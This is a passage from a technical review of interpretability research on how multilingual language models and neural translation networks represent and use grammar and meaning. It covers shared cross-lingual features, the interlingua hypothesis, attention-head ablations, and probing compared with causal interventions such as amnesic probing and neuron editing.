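The score is 1 if the five languages activate the feature equally often and 0 if only one activates it. A feature that only French and German activate, equally often, scores 0.43.

The average score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same with every mix of languages, and in Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In the model without English, the score peaked at layers 5 and 6, as clearly as in the others, so shared features in the middle layers do not depend on English. Harrasse and colleagues' own four-layer models had similar scores at every layer, so the architecture alone is not enough to produce this pattern, although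 they describe the shared space as a property of the architecture.

The overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84% as the proportion of English in the training data grew, so the result also does not show that an English-dominated model works without relying on English. A model could have a shared space whatever its training mix, and that space could move closer to English when most of the training text is English. This would fit Wendler and colleagues' account.

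A high score also does not prove that a feature represents meaning, since a feature for commas or for the start of a sentence would be active in many languages too. The attribution graphs are more informative because the groups of features that lead to a particular word were also most multilingual in the middle layers. However, the circuits for determiners such as "the" remained largely specific to one language.

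Near the output, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in a single language. When the researchers set one language's features to zero and added those of another, the equivalent word in the second language became much more likely, but making it the model's first choice usually took further changes. English had fewer such features than the other languages, perhaps because it is the default. The early layers were also partly language-specific, because the tokenizer, though trained on equal amounts of each language, cut Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers had to reassemble.

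Research on grammar suggests something similar. *The Same but Different* studied English and Chinese in multilingual and single-language models and reported evidence that a model uses the same internal circuit where the two languages share a grammatical process. This does not rule out separate circuits where the languages differ.

### Can single-language ability predict translation?

Brinton and colleagues' interlingua hypothesis is that a language model translates mainly with the mechanisms it uses for monolingual text. They derived three predictions from this hypothesis and tested each in a different way.

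The first is that a model's translation quality should depend on how well it handles each of the two languages, with nothing added for the particular pair. The researchers measured the BLEU scores of Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters, on all pairs of 18 languages. They then fitted two formulas. In the first, a and b are the model's scores on a single-language test in the source and target language:

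BLEU = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b

The second formula adds a term, β₃ab, for the combination. The table shows R², the share of the variation in BLEU that each formula accounts for.

| Single-language test | Llama, without product | Llama, with product | Aya, without product | Aya, with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (GlobalMMLU) | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Preference for grammatical sentences, size of margin | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
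| Preference for grammatical sentences, accuracy | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Scores on the knowledge questions predict translation quality well, and adding the product of the two languages' scores barely improves the prediction in any row. But the product is a poor measure of what is specific to a pair. If Spanish and Turkish had the same test score, the formula would predict the same BLEU for Portuguese-Spanish and Portuguese-Turkish, however much the model benefited from the similarity of Portuguese and Spanish. A pair-specific mechanism could therefore exist even if the product didn't improve the prediction.

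A second analysis avoids this problem. Brinton and colleagues gave each of 24 languages one number as a source and one as a target, then predicted each pair's BLEU score by adding the source's number to the target's. These sums explained 93% of the variation in BLEU for Llama and 88% for Aya, so effects specific to a pair can account for at most 7% and 12%. Much of the fit comes from the target language alone. Average BLEU varied 9.3 times as much between target languages as between source languages for Llama, and 3.9 times as much for Aya. The researchers note that BLEU may contribute to this difference because it counts matching sequences of words.

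These figures are evidence against the model having a separate route for every language pair. They are equally consistent with language-specific processing, provided the model has one way of reading and one way of writing each language. The amount of training data could also explain the link with the knowledge test, since a model trained on more text in a language will probably both answer questions and translate better in it. Brinton and colleagues observe that the scores in individual subjects largely follow the amount of data in each language.

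### Heads that serve more than one task

The second prediction is that translation and single-language tasks use some of the same components. To find the attention heads that matter for translation, Brinton and colleagues kept a correct translation r fixed and changed the source sentence in the prompt. The model's preference for the right source is

M = log p(r | matching source) − log p(r | different source)

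Patching every head separately would take too long, so they estimated each head's effect from its output z with each source and from the slope of M:

effect ≈ ∇M · (z with matching source − z with different source)

Only the content of the source sentence changes here, so the method finds heads that respond to what the sentence means or says.

The researchers tested all 56 directions among eight languages. In Llama, the strongest attention heads were in layers 13 and 14 of 32, and several were among the top 20 for every direction. Nearly all consistently favoured the correct translation or consistently worked against it, regardless of the language pair. Their effects were much smaller when the model only had to copy a sentence in the same language, so they are not general copying heads.

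Next, the researchers took the ten most helpful heads for each target language and replaced each head's output with its average output. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they did this to random heads in the same layers. The models' ability to distinguish right from wrong answers to the knowledge questions also fell more than with random heads.

Removing the heads had no special effect on grammar. Llama's preference for grammatical sentences fell by 0.092, compared with 0.069 after removing random heads, and Aya's fell by 0.026, compared with 0.045. Brinton and colleagues emphasize that the preference fell in all eight languages, but removing random heads also lowered it in seven of them. A more telling result is that the preference rose in all eight languages when they removed the heads that worked against correct translations.

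The overlap with the knowledge questions shows that some heads serve both tasks, but it does not show what information they carry. A head could move content from the source sentence or the question to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, without converting that content into a language-independent form. The experiment also measured the heads only at the last token of the prompt, so it does not cover what happens while the model processes the source sentence.

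### Teaching a model Xhosa without translations

The third prediction is that further training on text in one language alone can improve a trained model's translation of that language. Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and the smaller TinyAya on 100 million tokens. They trained one version of each model on unrelated texts, 80% in Xhosa (a South African language) and the rest in English, French and German, and the other version on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations. The table gives BLEU scores.

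| Direction and model | Before | Texts without translations | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English, Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| Xhosa to English, TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| English to Xhosa, Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| English to Xhosa, TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| French to English, Llama | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |
| French to English, TinyAya | 40.70 | 40.26 | 38.11 |

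For translation into English, training on texts without translations produced 99% of the improvement that training on sentence pairs did in Llama, and 73% in TinyAya. This result would be expected if the models already had a shared representation and only had to learn to map Xhosa to it. This test supports the hypothesis most directly of the three, because the researchers changed the training and observed the translations.

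The comparison is somewhat uneven. The sentence pairs contained no French or German, and Llama's French-English score fell by more than four points after training on them. That training may have damaged general abilities that also matter for Xhosa. Some of the gain may not depend on Xhosa text, because Llama's Xhosa-English score also rose from 16.84 to 19.13 when the researchers adapted it to German.

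Translation into Xhosa remained very poor with either kind of training. When Llama translated from English, training on texts without translations brought less than 40% of the improvement that sentence pairs did. Mapping a new language into an existing representation seems much easier than generating text in that language, so the results support a shared representation far more on the source side than on the target side.

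Both models had also finished their main training before the experiment began, and Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have needed translated text during that training to develop shared representations. They expect language models to translate by combining an interlingua with mechanisms specific to translation, such as the components that Todd and colleagues found for translating single words.

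## Whether the network uses what the layers contain

Most of the evidence about grammar and meaning in translation encoders comes from probes, which cannot show whether the network uses what a layer contains. Researchers have tested this directly by changing the vectors, but only for some levels of language.

### How a readable label can be useless

Suppose a network translates English into Chinese, whose verbs have no tense endings. Each of its vectors has two numbers, the first for the kind of action and the second for tense. To score the Chinese verb for "receive", the decoder multiplies the first number by 3 and the second by 0, then adds the results.

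| English verb | Vector | Probe's answer, from the second number | Decoder's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| receives | (2, 1) | Present | 6 |
| received | (2, −1) | Past | 6 |
| Either, with the second number set to zero | (2, 0) | None | 6 |

The probe is always right about tense, but tense never affects the score. It can stay in the vector because the ending "-ed" enters the network with the word, the layers pass on most of what they receive, and training gives the network little reason to remove it. (A real network would sometimes need tense for Chinese, for example to choose a particle that marks a completed action.)

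### Training networks that do not need the label

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created such cases deliberately. Their networks were trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar datasets in which all the subjects were singular, and others in which all the objects were. For comparison, they trained networks on the same number of pairs from the full dataset, where the property varied.

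The table shows how well a probe could then identify each property from an LSTM encoder. Guessing scores 50%.

| Property | Ready-made embeddings, property varied | Ready-made embeddings, property constant | Random initial embeddings, property varied | Random initial embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
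| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes scored almost the same whether or not the network had been trained on a task where the property could help. Much of the information came from embeddings already learned from ordinary text by another method. Without those embeddings the scores were lower, but still nearly the same for both kinds of training. The probes could not succeed by memorising words, because the relevant words in the test sentences were not in their training data.

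The rules for selecting the pairs matched existing labels on only 88% to 89% of sentences, so some pairs probably lacked the intended property. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which the network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors did the task equally well and retained less information about the "c", so spare capacity may be one reason networks keep information the task does not require.

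Control tasks with random labels cannot reveal this problem, because here the information really is in the vectors.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a way to test whether BERT, a masked language model, uses a property that its vectors contain. They train a linear classifier to predict the property's label from the vectors, then remove the directions it relies on. For a single direction, this is the same subtraction that Acevedo and colleagues used to remove syntax or meaning from a sentence's vector. They repeat the process, training a new classifier on the altered vectors each time, until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always giving the most frequent label. BERT then predicts words from the remaining vectors. If it makes more mistakes than it does after the same number of random directions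 are removed, the property probably mattered to its predictions.

For dependency labels, this procedure removed up to 738 of the 768 directions in each vector, leaving very little information of any kind. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) therefore repeated the test with two gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average vector of all other words. LEACE provably removes all the information that a linear classifier could use, while changing the vectors less. The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly.

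| What the researchers removed | Dependency labels | Detailed parts of speech | Basic parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.12 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| Label, repeated classifiers | 7.05 | 12.31 | 61.92 |
| Random directions, same number | 12.31 | 56.47 | 89.65 |
| Label, mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random directions, same number | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| Label, LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
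| Random directions, same number | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

Removing dependency labels with methods that erase less other information lowered BERT's score by 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and removing random directions with these methods barely lowered it. BERT therefore does use information related to dependency labels, but most of the original drop came from erasing other information as well. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original procedure, removing random directions did more damage than removing the dependency directions.

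By contrast, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy from the final layer whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal worsened predictions, but six properties are too few to establish this, and the number of directions removed varied widely.

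In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so the task was mostly copying. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 56.98%, and it fell to 33.28% when they also removed information about basic parts of speech. The loss was greatest for words that grammar largely determines, such as conjunctions, where accuracy fell from 78% to 4%. For nouns it fell from 43% to 34%.

Hiding the word also changed which layers mattered. With visible words, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although a probe could read that information from every layer with over 80% accuracy. With hidden words, removing it did the most damage at layer 12 and around layer 3. The layers where BERT uses parts of speech thus depend on its task, and they are not all near the bottom.

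Neither Ravichander and colleagues nor Elazar and colleagues tested translation networks. Their results show that a network may or may not use the information that can be read from its layers, so researchers have to test each property in the network they are studying.

### Deleting and changing neurons in a translation network

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, ran such a test on two-layer LSTM encoders. A neuron in their study is one of the 500 numbers in a token's vector at the top layer. They reasoned that separately trained networks should all learn what translation requires, so a neuron with a close counterpart in another network is probably important. They trained three networks for each of five target languages, plus three autoencoders, and gave each neuron i the score

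score(i) = max |ρ(xᵢ, yⱼ)|

Here xᵢ contains the neuron's values over the words of a text, yⱼ contains the values of any neuron j in another network, and ρ is their correlation. The score requires no linguistic labels.

The researchers then set neurons to zero in all the source vectors before the decoder ran. In an English-Spanish network, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered the score by 15 to 20 BLEU points, compared with only two or three for the 50 lowest-ranked. Three ways of ranking neurons gave similar results.

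The decoder clearly depends on the highest-ranked neurons, but this does not mean it depends on grammar. The top two neurons mostly recorded a word's position in the sentence, which explained 92% and 88% of the variation in their values. The third mostly recorded which word it was. Another neuron in the top ten distinguished between the first word of a noun phrase, later words in the phrase and words outside it, with 79% accuracy. However, deleting 50 neurons at once cannot show what this one contributes.

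Bau and colleagues therefore also tried to change one grammatical property at a time. They looked for the neurons that best predicted the property in the translation and moved those neurons' values from the average for one class, such as past tense, towards or beyond the average for the other. They counted the change as a success if the corresponding Spanish word then had the intended property.

| Change in the Spanish translation | Neurons changed | Success rate |
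|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

In the Spanish translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the verb changed from "apoyó" (supported) to "apoya" (supports). Changing the past to the present at the best setting lowered the BLEU score by about two points, so most of the translation remained intact. When the change failed, the source verb usually no longer corresponded to any Spanish word with a tense. Only 85 of 1,225 verbs stayed in the past.

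Bau and colleagues suggest that the network spreads number and gender over more neurons than tense. Another possible explanation for gender is that most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the network has to choose a different noun to change it, and often there may be no suitable one. In translating "The interested parties", it replaced the feminine "partes" with the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties.

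The English-Chinese network is close to the invented case. The researchers had to set its tense neuron to a far more extreme value than in the other networks before the translation changed, and it then changed to a form like "is supporting". A Chinese decoder may depend less on English tense, though neuron values may not be comparable between networks.

### Grammatical features in language models

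Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, made similar changes in two language models, Llama 3 and Aya 23, each with eight billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but breaks down a layer's vector instead of the feed-forward computation. It writes the vector x as

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + ε

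where b is a constant, each vᵢ is the direction of a feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

At the middle layer, the researchers looked for the features that most influenced probes for properties such as tense, number and gender. Many of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature shared by at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%. This result shows which features the probes rely on, but not whether the network uses them.

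To test the effect on the model's output, the researchers raised one feature far above its usual values while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They then had the unmodified model read the new translation and used a probe to check whether the translation's tense, number or gender had changed. Raising a single feature often changed the intended property and rarely changed others, but for some concepts one feature was often not enough.

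Brinkmann and colleagues changed the feature only at the last token, where the model was about to write the next word. Their experiment therefore shows that a shared feature can influence which form the model writes, but not that the model normally uses it to carry the tense of the source sentence into the translation. Bau and colleagues came closer to testing this because they changed the source vectors. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to adjust the strength of the change for each concept and language, and the model sometimes wrote nonsense as a result of the change. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

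### Syntax that does not reach the answer

A model can also fail to use information that would help it. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested this with sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is to leave in the first sentence and John in the second, so a model that always chooses the nearest name is wrong after "promised". The test had 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type.

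Across seven language models, probes identified the right person more often than the models' answers did. The gap was largest in a small Qwen3 model on sentences with verbs like "promise". The table compares that model with a larger Qwen3 model on these sentences. Both were trained to follow instructions.

| Measure | Qwen3 (0.6B) | Qwen3 (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a direct question | 25.0% | 79.2% |
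| Choice between two paraphrases | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Choice between two options, averaged over both orders | 50.0% | 93.8% |
| Best probe | 90.3% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the models contain the relation but fail to use it in their answers. The small model's probe may rely heavily on recognising particular verbs, because its accuracy fell by at least 30 points on verbs missing from its training data. The larger model's probe passed this test, but the gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's answers depends on the question format. The gap is 42 points with paraphrases and only six with both orders of the options. The larger model therefore has the relation available but uses it much better in some formats than in others.

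Adding the direction found by the probe to the small model's vectors did not change any of the answers examined, even at large strengths. Replacing vectors with those from another sentence did help, but in the two instruction-trained models it helped most about ten layers above the layer where the probe read the relation most accurately. In two models without this training, those two layers were the same or close together.

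These models answered questions and did not translate. Translation may not need the relation at all, since the German "Johann versprach Maria zu gehen", like the English, does not state who goes.

Other work also finds that the information inside a model can differ from what its output shows. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on English sentences and distorted versions of them. On Swedish sentences in Google's Gemma 2, the probe ranked a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's own probabilities. The review by Graichen and colleagues found that language models' performance differed clearly between types of syntax, but the success of probing studies did not.

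### Limits of interventions

Interventions can affect more than their target. In GPT-2, Hardy and Padó removed features that were more active in sentences with errors in subject-verb agreement. This raised the log likelihood of the incorrect sentences by 0.26, as expected if the features detect errors, but it also raised that of the correct sentences by 0.23. The features apparently affected sentences of this kind with or without errors. Setting a neuron to zero can also produce a vector unlike any the decoder received in training, which may account for part of the loss in BLEU.

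Conversely, the lack of an effect does not prove that a network ignores a property, because the network can compensate for what it loses. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can use, so later layers could rebuild the labels from what remained. In the pruned translation encoders, some roles moved to other attention heads as training continued.

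Several explanations may also fit the same result. Elazar and colleagues checked their method by giving the removed label back to BERT and retraining its prediction step. For basic parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.92% to 97.26%. The label seems to have supplied what BERT lacked, but it must also have given BERT a hint about the word, because accuracy ended above the original 94.12%. This makes it hard to tell how much of the recovery comes from repairing the damage.

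Combining removal with insertion helps rule out some explanations. Removing a language model's translation heads ruins its translations, but perhaps only because later layers lose their usual input. That loss cannot explain why adding the average outputs of translation and language heads makes a model translate without instructions.

Features from a sparse autoencoder, like those from a transcoder, describe only an approximation of the model, and they can be unstable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for synonyms that would disrupt these features. In GPT-2, after one word was replaced, the 20 most active features had an average overlap of only 0.37 with the original 20, where 1 means identical sets. Part of this difference may reflect real changes in the model, since such replacements also changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

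### Which levels have causal evidence in translation

| Level | Evidence from changing a network that translates | Evidence only from probes |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms | Tense, number and gender, in LSTM encoders and language models | Parts of speech and full morphological labels |
| Syntax | Indirect: attention heads that link verbs with subjects and objects survive pruning | Dependency labels, CCG supertags and phrases |
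| Meaning | Concepts and senses of isolated words, in language models | Semantic tags and semantic relations |

The evidence that translation networks use what their layers contain is strongest for tense, because changing one neuron in the source vectors often changed the verb in the translation. Experiments that move concepts between prompts provide comparable evidence for word meaning, but only for isolated words in language models. Classifiers can identify the sense of an ambiguous noun in a sentence from a translation encoder with over 90% accuracy, but whether the network uses that information still needs to be tested in a similar way.

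The pruning results suggest that translation depends on some heads that track grammatical relations, but those heads may survive pruning because of something else they do. A more direct test would be to swap the subject and object information in the vectors for "Obama receives Netanyahu", leave the words intact, and check whether the German translation has Netanyahu receiving Obama.

The strongest evidence that the network uses what its layers contain thus concerns word forms, which are popularly said to be represented in the low layers. Yet Bau and colleagues changed tense in the top layer of the encoder, whose vectors the decoder reads. Even if a verb's tense is easiest to read from a lower layer, the decoder can use that information only if it reaches the top layer.
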